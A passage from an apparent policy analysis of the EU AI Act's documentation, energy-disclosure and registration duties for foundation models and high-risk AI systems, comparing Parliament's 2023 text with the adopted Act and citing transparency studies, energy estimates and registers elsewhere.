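If the two graders would have agreed on 30% of the grades by chance, a kappa of 0.74 would mean that they actually agreed on about 82%. This is good consistency, but they could apply the scale consistently and still misread the law.

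BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience research project, came first with 36 points, or 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 25, Anthropic 7 and the German developer Aleph Alpha 5. Providers generally did badly on copyrighted data, energy and computing, risk mitigation, and evaluation. Parliament's text required them to explain why any risks they left unmitigated could not be mitigated, and none did.

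Open and closed developers tended to fail in different areas. EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly, received 19 of 20 points for data and computing resources. Google's PaLM 2, a closed model, received 11 of 12 for deployment. A developer can track deployment more easily when customers must get access through it.

To judge whether full compliance was feasible, the researchers took the better of OpenAI's and BLOOM's grades on each requirement, which gave a combined total of 42. They concluded that providers could comply. The total shows that at least one of the two organisations was already doing well on most of the 12 requirements, but it is weaker evidence that one company could meet them all at once. A research project with no product to protect can describe its data freely, while a company that controls access can describe its customers. Combining the two approaches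 may be harder than following either one.

The 12 requirements scored also left out several of the most substantive ones, which outsiders could not judge, so Bommasani and colleagues warned that their results understated how hard full compliance would be. They devised the grading scales themselves and did not present their reading of the draft as a legal interpretation. They used only public information, so a developer that gave its customers excellent documentation in private could have scored badly. Point (e) would have accepted such documentation, because it did not require publication.

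### Disclosure since then

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which some of the same researchers run, scores companies on 100 items of public information. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall after 2024 is partly due to revised indicators, several of which are stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) page. Companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

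Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI received no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher, averaging about five times as many points as the rest on the data, computing and other resources behind their models. One likely reason is that business customers ask for this information and can switch suppliers, but with only four such companies it is hard to be sure.

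Companies that had signed the Code of Practice scored slightly higher on the index than those that had not, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is weak evidence of whether the Code works, because companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The index also does not cover documents that a developer shares only with the AI Office or its customers.

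The public summary of training content is easier for outsiders to check. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty began. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but many of the large developers had released updated models since the official template came out. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements.

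The search found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Blankvoort and colleagues graded all five on up to 242 points. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, which shows that a developer can fill in the template well. Phi-4 got a D and an F. Microsoft answered a question about public training data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Phi-4's grades may be harsh, since Microsoft had not labelled the document as the summary the Act requires. The survey also predates the start of enforcement in August 2026.

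Mojica-Hanke and colleagues studied the period just after that date. They collected more than 4.2 million "cards", the pages where people describe their models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, and found that 1,394 of them referred to the Act. Of these, 1,129 mainly claimed compliance or stated who was responsible for it, often in a sentence or two, and rarely explained how anyone had complied. One developer thought its model was outside the rules because it believed the Act set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, but that figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

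The low number of references to the Act is weak evidence of non-compliance, because the Act does not require developers to mention it on a card, and many of these projects have no documentation duty. The content of the cards matters more to someone building a product. A card that tells users to ensure their own compliance does not help the hiring firm meet a responsibility it already had. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also cite a study that compared 100 model cards with Annex IV and found that they usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety and interpretability.

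### Trade secrets

Developers have a serious objection to documentation duties. A rival that learns how a company mixed its training data or designed its model can skip months of expensive experiments, and the company cannot take the information back. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left details of GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data out of its report on the model.

The usual reply is that developers can disclose information confidentially, and the adopted Act largely takes this approach. Authorities must protect any trade secrets they receive under Article 53. Developers must give information to downstream providers, but "without prejudice" to the protection of intellectual property and confidential business information. The training summary is the only document specific to general-purpose models that developers must publish, and it need not be technically detailed.

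This answers the objection well for regulators but less well for customers, because Alder's developer may have thousands of them, including competitors, and could not easily trace a leak. The exception for trade secrets creates the opposite problem, because the developer initially decides what is secret and the hiring firm may never learn what the developer withheld.

But most of what the hiring firm needs would not help anyone copy Alder. It needs error rates for different groups, a list of languages the model handles poorly and notice when it changes. Annex XII lists the model's architecture, but a developer could withhold it with almost no harm to the firm and still explain how the model behaves. Training data are harder to divide this way, because their origin may reveal both a commercial method and a likely source of bias.

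Some of the reluctance to disclose has more to do with legal risk than with competition. During the final negotiations in 2023, Stanford CRFM estimated the cost to developers of disclosing each item in its own proposed transparency report. It expected minimal costs for most items, including computing power and evaluation results, but some cost for data sources, partly because lawyers might have to review information that could expose the developer to claims. The estimates excluded the cost of legal staff. Companies understandably want to avoid lawsuits over copyrighted training material, but that does not make the material a trade secret. One purpose of the public summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

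Confidentiality also means fewer people can spot a mistake. Parliament's text put more emphasis on public disclosure, and Bommasani and colleagues doubted that the adopted Act would produce much more accountability when so few people could see the documents. Journalists and researchers can compare published claims with a model's behaviour and complain when they don't match. Annex XI documentation goes to the authorities only on request, so years could pass before anyone outside the developer read an inadequate file.

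## Energy use and environmental requirements

Point (d) of Parliament's Article 28b(2) covered the energy and other resources that a foundation model uses. Measuring consumption, disclosing it and reducing it are separate duties, since a developer can measure its consumption without disclosing it, or disclose it without reducing it. Parliament wanted developers of foundation models to measure and reduce their consumption, whereas the adopted Act mainly requires them to disclose it, and only to the authorities.

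### Parliament's duties for models and high-risk systems

The European Parliament required developers to design their models so that they could measure and log the energy and resources consumed and, where technically feasible, other environmental effects over the model's whole life. Because a data centre may run dozens of models at once, metering the building would not have been enough. Developers would have had to work out which model each server was running, both during training and over years of later use.

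Developers also had to use "applicable standards" to cut energy use, resource use and waste, and to make the model more efficient. Parliament suspended this duty until the standards were published, which was reasonable because nobody could have said how efficient a model had to be. But even in force, the duty would not have capped energy use, resource use or waste, because a developer could have met an efficiency standard and then trained a model ten times larger.

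Parliament did not expressly require developers to disclose their energy measurements. A model's entry in the public register would have included computing power and training time, which outsiders could have used to roughly estimate its energy use.

Most of Article 28b adapted duties that the Commission's 2021 proposal already set for high-risk systems, but the energy duty had no counterpart there. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder, Herbrich and Hacker, 2024) finds that the proposal mentioned the environment mostly as something AI might help, and in a section on voluntary commitments. The Council's 2022 text was no different. Parliament added energy duties for high-risk systems and foundation models at the same time. High-risk systems would have had to log their energy consumption in every phase of their life. Their technical documentation would have had to state the energy used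 in development and the amount expected in use, instead of including an entry on computing resources.

Parliament was stricter about reducing energy use for foundation models than for high-risk systems. For high-risk systems, the call to save energy appeared only in a recital, which creates no duty. Under a longer-term plan in the recitals, the Commission would write a common method and companies would report comparable figures, which the Commission would use as a baseline for deciding whether to propose sustainability targets.

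The two sets of duties would have depended on each other. The small firm's CV-ranking tool, for example, uses Alder through an API. Almost all the electricity for a ranking is used in the data centre that runs Alder, so the firm's own logs would record very little of it. The firm could have stated the tool's expected consumption only if Alder's developer had measured it and passed on the figure.

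### What the adopted Act kept

The final Act went further on disclosure than the additions to codes of practice that the presidency of the Council of the European Union suggested in November 2023. Annex XI requires developers to disclose the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (European Union, 2024), even for general-purpose models without systemic risk, unless those models are open-source. If the consumption is unknown, developers may estimate it from the computing resources they used.

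The documentation requirements for high-risk systems no longer cover energy, but they again cover computing resources. Developers of general-purpose models therefore have to document more about energy than makers of high-risk systems do, which is unusual in the Act.

| | Measuring | Disclosing | Reducing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament: foundation models | Build in the means to measure and log consumption | Computing power and training time in the public register; no express energy entry | Use applicable standards, once published |
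| Parliament: high-risk systems | Log energy use in all phases | Energy used in development and expected in use | Recital only |
| Adopted Act: general-purpose models | No express duty; estimates allowed | Known or estimated energy, to authorities on request | Voluntary |
| Adopted Act: high-risk systems | No express duty | Computing resources only | Voluntary |

*Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains two provisions that still aim to reduce consumption. Under Article 40(2), the Commission must request standards on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume, and on developing general-purpose models efficiently. Under Article 95(2), the AI Office and the member states encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which can cover energy-efficient programming, for example. A single company may write its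 own code of conduct.

The standards will matter less than they would have under Parliament's text, where their publication would have started a binding duty to reduce energy consumption. The adopted Act has no such duty, so a developer that ignores an efficiency standard breaks no rule. The standards could still help by settling how to calculate the Annex XI energy figure.

The standards are also late. The Bundesnetzagentur reports that the standards bodies have yet to deliver them, so the detailed requirements for documenting energy use remain undefined. If Article 28b(2)(d) had become law, its duty to reduce energy use would probably still be on hold in December 2026.

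The Commission has paid for a study on how to measure the energy use and emissions of AI. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports that the study's consultation ran until 15 May. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission asked companies what data they could obtain on computing, electricity and hardware, and which performance indicators would suit AI. The answers will also inform a possible energy and emissions label. Parliament had roughly this kind of common method in mind three years earlier, but it is still being studied.

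### Does the duty cover use after training?

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and for a popular model it can soon consume more energy than training did. The Act does not mention inference in connection with energy. Its phrase "energy consumption of the model" is broad enough to include inference, and MLex's summary describes the duty as covering training and operations. But the phrase appears in a list of information about the model's development, which favours a narrower reading that excludes inference.

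Ebert and Herbrich accept that Annex XI doesn't cover the energy used for inference, but argue that another duty could provide this information. Developers must tell downstream providers how to integrate a model, and a company can't rent the right amount of hardware without knowing how much computing each answer needs. That information would allow a rough calculation of energy per answer. The argument works for a company that runs the model itself but is weak for one that uses an API, because an API user rents no hardware.

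The voluntary Code of Practice fills some of the gap. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026) note in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* that it includes a request for signatories to document the computing used for inference, but that a company could leave the Code on the ground that this request exceeds the Act. The Commission has a firmer option, since Article 53 lets it specify calculation methods and amend the annexes through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Ebert and Herbrich want it to use this power to add inference to both sets of documentation.

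None of these energy figures has to be published, and downstream providers have no clear right to them. A company that downloads a model can measure the electricity its own machines use. *VERA* (2026), a dashboard for assessing language models against the Act, records the electricity that an evaluation run uses on the evaluating institution's hardware. Such measurements do not cover the energy used in training.

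### Estimating a training run

Because the Act accepts estimates based on computing, it is worth seeing how good they are. The calculation is short:

energy in kWh = training FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × 3,600) × kW per chip × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.5 means cooling and other overheads use half as much energy as the computers do. A chip's useful speed is well below its advertised peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

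Training a model at the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, on chips that do 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. At 1 kW per chip, this uses about 6.9 GWh before overheads, roughly the yearly electricity use of 660 average American homes. Alder, at five times the threshold, would need about 35 GWh.

Every input except the number of FLOP is uncertain, as the following variations show.

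| Assumptions | Energy for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, 1 kW per chip, no overheads | 6.9 GWh |
| Slower in practice: 3 × 10^14 | 9.3 GWh |
| Faster in practice: 5 × 10^14 | 5.6 GWh |
| 0.7 kW, for the chip alone | 4.9 GWh |
| 1.3 kW, with the chip's share of the server | 9.0 GWh |
| Overheads at a PUE of 1.58 | 11.0 GWh |
| Everything favourable: 5 × 10^14, 0.7 kW, PUE 1.1 | 4.3 GWh |
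| Everything unfavourable: 3 × 10^14, 1.3 kW, PUE 1.58 | 19.0 GWh |

Two honest developers could therefore report figures more than four times apart for the same amount of training. The PUE of 1.58 was the global average in 2023, according to Ebert and Herbrich. They recommend that developers measure electricity at the servers and report the PUE separately, which shows how much of the energy went to computing. A total of 10 GWh could mean 9.1 GWh of computing in an efficient building (PUE 1.1) or 6.3 GWh in an average one (PUE 1.58).

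One proposal for estimating unmeasured energy use is to multiply chip-hours by the manufacturer's peak power figure. The result is meant to be an upper limit, since chips rarely run at full power, but this holds only if the power figure covers the whole server. A chip's own rating leaves out the server's other processors, memory and fans, so the total can be too low.

Better data than estimates often exist. Ebert and Herbrich cite a 2023 industry survey in which 66% of data centres could track power at least for each rack of servers. They assume that large developers already measure their power use, since electricity costs them so much, and worry that some will report estimates anyway to protect sensitive information. Annex XI allows an estimate only where the consumption is unknown, but a regulator would have trouble proving what a company knew. *Measuring What Matters*, a review by the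 ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, found that indirect estimates are widely used for training energy use.

### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation covers one successful training run, but developers also run experiments, abandon models and repeat failed runs. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 5.7% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2024, while research and development took 64.5%. If energy use followed the same proportions, developers would use about 11 GWh on research and development for each GWh of final training. The ratio is only a guide because spending may not match energy use, but a figure for the final run alone would clearly omit most of the work. The phrase "energy consumption of the model" leaves it unclear whether developers must count the rest.

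Fine-tuning a model adds to the energy used in training it. Training BLOOMZ-7B, a small open language model, took 51,686 kWh, and fine-tuning it took another 7,571 kWh, about 15% as much. Ebert and Herbrich cite these measurements from Sasha Luccioni, a researcher on AI's environmental effects, and colleagues.

Inference for a widely used model soon uses more energy than the final training run. ChatGPT answers an estimated 2.5 billion requests a day. At 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) per request, Google's figure for a typical text prompt, a service of that size would use as much energy as the 6.9 GWh training run in 12 days. At 18 Wh per request, an outside estimate for GPT-5, it would do so in under four hours.

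Electricity use is only part of the environmental effect. Generating the same 6.9 GWh would release about 350 tonnes of carbon dioxide at 50 grams per kWh, which is possible on a mostly nuclear or hydroelectric grid. At 600 grams per kWh, which is more typical of coal and gas, it would release about 4,200 tonnes. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, objects that the Act does not require figures for actual carbon emissions or for the "embodied" impact of making the hardware. The Act does not require figures for water either.

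### What companies publish

In 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 Wh. An overview of measurement methods from the Direction générale des Entreprises, part of the French economy ministry, describes Google's approach as a "full-stack" measurement of energy, carbon and water in its working data centres, which makes it more realistic than a laboratory test. But it covers only inference for language models, not training, images or video.

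Google's use of the median also makes its figure unreliable for estimating total energy use. If 90 out of 100 prompts used 0.24 Wh each and the other ten, which asked for long reasoning, used 18 Wh each, the median would be 0.24 Wh but the average would be about 2 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would then underestimate the total by a factor of about eight. Google published neither the average nor the number of prompts.

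The same year, the French developer Mistral instead used a life-cycle analysis, which can count the manufacture of hardware as well as its operation. Mistral reported 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer from its chat assistant. It did not report watt-hours, and calculating electricity use from the emissions figure would require the carbon intensity of the grid and the share of emissions that came from making equipment. Google's typical prompt and Mistral's 400-token answer may also be quite different tasks.

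Outsiders estimated the 18 Wh figure for GPT-5, which applies to an answer of 1,000 tokens and is 75 times Google's figure. The difference may be partly real, because reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and partly error, because outsiders have to guess which hardware OpenAI uses and how many requests it processes together. Using the 18 Wh estimate, Ebert and colleagues calculate that ChatGPT could consume as much electricity in a year as over a million American homes. With Google's figure, the same calculation gives about 21,000 homes. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that such totals rest on third-party estimates and proxies, which is a good reason not to rely on either number.

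Standard tests would avoid several of these problems. Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, co-authors of the 2026 paper, work on the AI Energy Score, which runs models on the same hardware and tasks. In its December 2025 results, reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning, and some used 150 to 700 times as much as their own base model. Model size was a poor guide to energy use.

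A test on standard hardware doesn't capture how a company runs its own service, where it may answer repeated questions from memory or process many requests at once. The test also needs companies to take part. An Energy Institute article quotes Luccioni as saying that closed-model providers are reluctant to join the scheme and that pressure from their business customers is needed instead.

Total energy use can rise even when each prompt uses little energy. Google put the energy of an average web search at 0.3 Wh in 2009, slightly more than a Gemini prompt used in 2025. Over the same period, the estimated number of searches rose from 792 billion to about 5 trillion a year. If every search in 2025 had used Gemini, searches would have used about five times as much energy as in 2009. (Ebert and colleagues say six times, but that is the increase in the number of searches.) Google does not use Gemini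 for every search, but the example shows why Ebert and colleagues want companies to publish each system's yearly energy use, its number of requests and the spread of energy per request.

### AI law or energy law?

The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report their energy, water, waste heat and renewable power every year, under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), but the EU sets no binding limits. Germany goes further, requiring its data centres to reach a power usage effectiveness (PUE) between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on their age, and to run entirely on renewable electricity from January 2027.

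Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* (2025) reports the argument for keeping energy rules out of the AI Act, which is that the Act applies across all sectors and extra duties could slow innovation and burden small providers. The Act's structure supports this view because it sorts AI by the harm it may do, and a harmless video generator can use far more electricity than a tool that decides who gets a loan. Ebert and Herbrich, who conclude that all AI systems should undergo a sustainability assessment, also say that carbon footprint often has little to do with a system's risk class. One could equally conclude from this that a law built on risk classes is the wrong place for energy rules.

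A second argument is that companies already have enough reason to save energy. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026), estimates that electricity makes up 30% to 50% of a data centre's operating costs. However, a company that lowers the cost of each answer may then sell many more answers, which could offset the energy saved. Power plants in the EU also need emission allowances from a total capped by the EU, so saving electricity in a European data centre may partly just free allowances for others to use.

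Ebert and colleagues argue that energy reporting rules for data centres cannot show how much energy any individual model uses. Two data centres may report the same consumption even if one runs efficient search software and the other runs a reasoning model that needs hundreds of times more energy per request, so neither report helps a company choose between models. They compared eleven jurisdictions and found that only the EU requires energy disclosure for models, and that none requires public figures for inference.

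If Alder's developer trains it in Texas, the EU's data-centre rules do not apply, but the AI Act applies once the developer sells Alder in the EU. For a model trained abroad, the Act's Annex XI may be the only EU rule that requires anyone to record its energy use.

Developers could object that energy figures reveal trade secrets. Ebert and colleagues reply that too many unknown factors affect inference, such as caching, scheduling and cooling, for a rival to work out the design. That is persuasive for inference but less so for training, because anyone can run the formula above in reverse. If a developer reports 6.9 GWh of server energy and rivals know which chips it used, they can estimate its training compute, which many companies now keep secret. The estimate would be rough, and reporting combined yearly totals for several models would protect the developer better.

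On the most ambitious reading, the Act's risk assessments already cover energy use. Article 1 lists environmental protection alongside fundamental rights among the interests the Act protects, and Ebert and Herbrich argue that references to risks to fundamental rights therefore include environmental risks. The maker of a high-risk system would then have to consider its climate effects under Article 9, and the developer of a systemic-risk model would have to do so under Article 55. But Parliament had expressly named the environment in its risk duty for foundation models, and the negotiators removed that reference. The argument is especially hard to make for Article 55, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and less capable models can also waste electricity.

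The two positions are closer than they look, because Ebert and Herbrich want changes in both fields of law. Their twelve proposals include public energy figures for models under the AI Act, and binding efficiency and renewable-energy targets for data centres under the Energy Efficiency Directive. This division makes sense because only the developer can connect a quantity of electricity to a particular model, so measurement and disclosure belong with its other duties under the AI Act. An AI regulator has no special competence to decide how much electricity Europe should use for AI, or where it should come from. Their longer-term ideas, such as tradable energy budgets for AI companies and limits on training during peak demand, would also be easier to run as energy policy.

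Parliament's energy-reduction duty fell awkwardly between energy and AI regulation. It concerned model design, which energy regulators know little about, but it depended on efficiency standards that AI regulators did not have.

Data-centre law may not supply the missing public information either. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report from April 2026 that American technology companies had successfully lobbied the EU to keep data-centre emissions secret. The Commission publishes only aggregates of the figures it collects. A German rule that obliges data centres to tell their customers each year how much energy they used would help, because a developer that rents its computers would then have a measured figure for its Annex XI documentation. Ebert and Herbrich want the same rule across the EU, for cloud providers too. The Commission could propose it in the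 new energy-efficiency legislation that its *Post-2030 Energy efficiency framework* (2026) announcement schedules for the last quarter of 2026.

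## Registration in a public database

Point (g) of Parliament's list would have required developers to register every foundation model in the EU database of high-risk systems. The adopted Act leaves models out of that database. Instead, developers must notify the Commission of systemic-risk models, and the Commission must publish a list of them.

### Registration, notification, listing and licensing

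People often use "registration" loosely for several procedures that tell the public very different amounts.

| Procedure | What happens | Who learns of it | Does the company need permission? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company enters prescribed information in a database | Usually the public | No | High-risk systems under Article 49 |
| Notification | The company tells the regulator | The regulator | No | Systemic-risk models under Article 52(1) |
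| Listing | The regulator publishes names | The public | No | Systemic-risk models under Article 52(6) |
| Licensing | The regulator grants or refuses permission | Varies | Yes | New medicines in the EU |

The maker of a CV-ranking tool must register it before selling it. Unlike a licence, registration doesn't require an official's approval, so the company can start selling once it has filled in the form and met the other requirements.

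### The register of high-risk systems

The database covers the uses listed in Annex III, but not AI in regulated products.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, the maker of the hiring tool must give its contact details, the tool's name and intended purpose, a concise description of the data it uses and how it works, and the member states where it is available. It must also say whether the tool is still on sale or has been recalled, and upload its declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The instructions are probably the most informative item because they must state the tool's accuracy and known limitations. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed replacing the instructions with a simple explanation of the system's logic.

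Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system. They link to the provider's entry and summarise their assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where applicable, data protection. Parliament's version of the registration form also included questions about human oversight, the outcomes the deployer wanted, and who was responsible for the decisions.

Private employers don't have to register, although a recital reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* lets them register voluntarily. The register will therefore show that a hiring tool exists, but usually not which companies use it. A rejected applicant would have to learn the tool's name from someone else before looking it up.

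Most of the database will be public and machine-readable, but the European Commission's *Article 71* page lists two exceptions. Only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can see entries for systems that companies are testing in real-world conditions, unless the provider agrees to publication. Entries for certain systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a closed section. Providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally instead of in the EU database, according to Article 49 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act.

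Entries in the closed section are also shorter. *Annex II*, by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, marks the fields that do not apply to police and border systems. These fields include the description of the data and operating logic, the instructions for use, and the deployer's summaries of its impact assessments. There is a reasonable case for keeping secret how a system detects forged passports, since forgers could use the details. But that does not justify hiding the system's name and purpose, because asylum seekers have few other ways of finding out that such a tool assessed their case.

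### Systems that claim an exemption

A provider that thinks its Annex III system is too minor to count as high-risk must still register it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing this duty. It defended the idea in a presentation to national governments, which the Council circulated as *Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2025). The Commission said that providers would still have to document why the exemption applied, that authorities could ask for that document and fine companies that abused the exemption, and that anyone could complain. It added that companies with exempt systems would no longer risk penalties for failing to register.

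*A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators saw a possible loophole. The critics had the better argument, because an authority cannot ask for the reasoning behind a system it has never heard of, and members of the public cannot complain about one.

In May 2026, negotiators restored the duty to register AI systems that providers consider not high-risk (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*). A recital in the final text calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but says the form should be simpler (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendment deletes two of the nine fields (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These were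 a short summary of why the system was not high-risk and the member states where it was available (earlier text in Future of Life Institute, *Annex VIII*).

A provider must still name the exemption condition it relies on. If a company says its tool ranks job applicants but claims that it performs only a "narrow procedural task", a reader can see the contradiction. A vaguer description, such as "supports recruitment workflows", gives the reader nothing to check, whereas the deleted summary might have revealed the problem. The loss of the country field also inconveniences national authorities, because an Irish official can no longer use the database to find the exempted tools sold in Ireland.

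### A database that has not opened

None of this can be tested yet. In July, Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would not have the database ready until the second half of 2027.

The 2026 amendments did not postpone the duty to register, as Henning also noted, but the Commission confirmed in its presentation to governments that such duties have no practical effect until Article 6 applies. The same should be true for exempted systems, because the exemption is also in Article 6. That article starts to apply to the uses in Annex III on 2 December 2027, which leaves the Commission little time if the database is late again.

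The register will also be incomplete when it opens, because the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market extends to registration. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warns in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the exemption gives companies an incentive to launch their riskier systems early. For several years, a journalist who cannot find a hiring tool in the database won't know whether its maker broke the law or started selling it early enough to be exempt.

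### Parliament's entry for a foundation model

Parliament wrote a separate form for foundation models, Section C of Annex VIII. Besides names and contact details, the European Parliament wanted developers to provide and keep up to date:

- a description of the data sources used in development;
- the model's capabilities and limitations;
- its reasonably foreseeable risks, the measures taken against them, and any risks that remained, with an explanation of why the developer could not mitigate them;
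- the computing power and training time, and other information about the model's size and power;
- its performance, including on public or industry benchmarks;
- the results of relevant internal and external tests;
- the member states where it was or had been available.

The entry on remaining risks was the most demanding. Parliament's risk duty required developers to document these risks, and the register would have made that document partly public. A developer would in effect have had to tell its customers and competitors what its model could still do and why the developer could not stop it. Developers would have had some room to limit what they disclosed, since the form required a description of "relevant" test results without defining the word.

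The registration form had no field for energy use. It mentioned the model's "power", but the word comes after computing power and training time and seems to mean capability, not electricity.

The drafting was careless in places. The heading of Section C cites point (e) of Article 28b, which covers documentation, but the duty to register was in point (g). Such mistakes are easy to correct, but they suggest that negotiators had not worked on the form for long.

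Parliament also added one line to the form for high-risk systems, to record the foundation model's trade name and a reference that would make the model traceable. This would have let the register link products to the models inside them. The adopted form includes the system's name but not the model's.

### Notification and the Commission's list

Article 52 of the adopted Act requires the developer of a model that meets the test for high-impact capabilities to notify the Commission within two weeks. Under Recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the two weeks start when the model meets the requirements or when it becomes known that it will. Developers plan large training runs and reserve the computers well in advance, so a company can know before training ends that its model will pass the compute threshold. The Commission may therefore hear of a model months before the public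 does.

This is an advantage over Parliament's register, which would have listed a model only from about its release. But the notification is not public and covers only the most capable models.

The Commission must publish a list of the names of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and trade secrets. That exception makes most sense for models still in training, whose existence may itself be a secret, and would be hard to use for a model that anyone can buy.

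It is unclear whether the Commission had published the list by December 2026. Without one, outsiders have to use estimates of training compute to work out which models are subject to the strictest duties, and many developers no longer disclose their training compute. Enforcement has revealed little more. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about the safety and security of models. The Commission did not name the developers that received those questions, but it reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the most advanced models.

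### Llama 3.1 405B under three schemes

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is now an old model but a good example, because Meta published an unusual amount about it. The table uses Meta's figures to compare what the public would learn from Parliament's form, from the register entry for a hiring tool built on the model, and from the Commission's list.

| Information | Parliament's entry for the model | Entry for the hiring tool under the adopted Act | Commission's list |
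|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Meta | The toolmaker | Probably Meta |
| Name of the model | Llama 3.1 405B | Not required | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Data | About 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources | The information the tool uses, such as CVs and job descriptions | Nothing required |
| Computing | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP; 30.84 million chip-hours | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| Performance | 88.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | The tool's accuracy, in its instructions | Nothing required |
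| Risks | Possible inaccurate or biased answers; tests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and harm to children | Known risks of the tool, in its instructions | Systemic risk, without details |
| Countries | Member states where the model is available | Member states where the tool is available | Nothing required |

The public would clearly learn the most from Parliament's entry. Although the form did not cover energy, a reader could estimate the chips' electricity use from the entry. At 700 watts per chip, 30.84 million chip-hours come to about 21.6 GWh for the chips alone.

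But the example also shows how easily a developer could fill in the form without disclosing much. The phrase "publicly available sources" describes most of the internet. Meta explained the remaining risks partly by noting that testing could not cover every scenario, which is true of any model and does not explain why a particular risk remains. The form set no standard for answers, so its usefulness would have depended on whether someone rejected inadequate ones.

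Even a complete Commission list might not include this model yet, because developers have extra time to comply for older models.

### What other registers have achieved

Experience with public-sector registers mostly suggests that they end up incomplete. British central government departments have had to publish records of their important algorithmic tools since 2024. In January 2025, the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records, though the departments surely used more tools than that. The government had imposed the duty through policy, without fines.

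US federal agencies have to publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, examined inventories from 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Some agencies had listed uses that turned out not to be AI. These were large organisations with a legal duty to report and little commercial reason to hide anything, so a register of private products could easily be less accurate unless someone checks the entries.

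The public AI registers that Amsterdam and Helsinki opened in 2020 show that entries can be good. Their entries explain in plain language what data a system uses, how people oversee it and whom to contact. But the cities wrote them voluntarily about their own systems. A company has more reason to be vague, because its customers, rivals and potential litigants can read what it writes about its product.

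China has much more experience with registering private companies' algorithms. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of starting the service. The regulator published the first 30 in August 2022, including algorithms from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. It publishes a short description of each algorithm's purpose and basic operation, but not the self-assessment that providers also submit.

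The Chinese filings show that a government can quickly get large technology companies to register their algorithms. They are weaker evidence that registration informs the public, because the published descriptions are brief and general.

China's rules also show how registration can become licensing. Public-facing generative AI services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and complete a filing, and in practice companies wait for the regulator's acceptance before they launch. By the end of 2024, the authorities had accepted 302 such services. This procedure shares the name "filing" with another that doesn't let officials block a launch. Parliament's registration duty didn't give officials that power either, and anyone who objects to the duty as a disguised licence would have to explain how officials could have acquired it.

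### Is a public register worth having?

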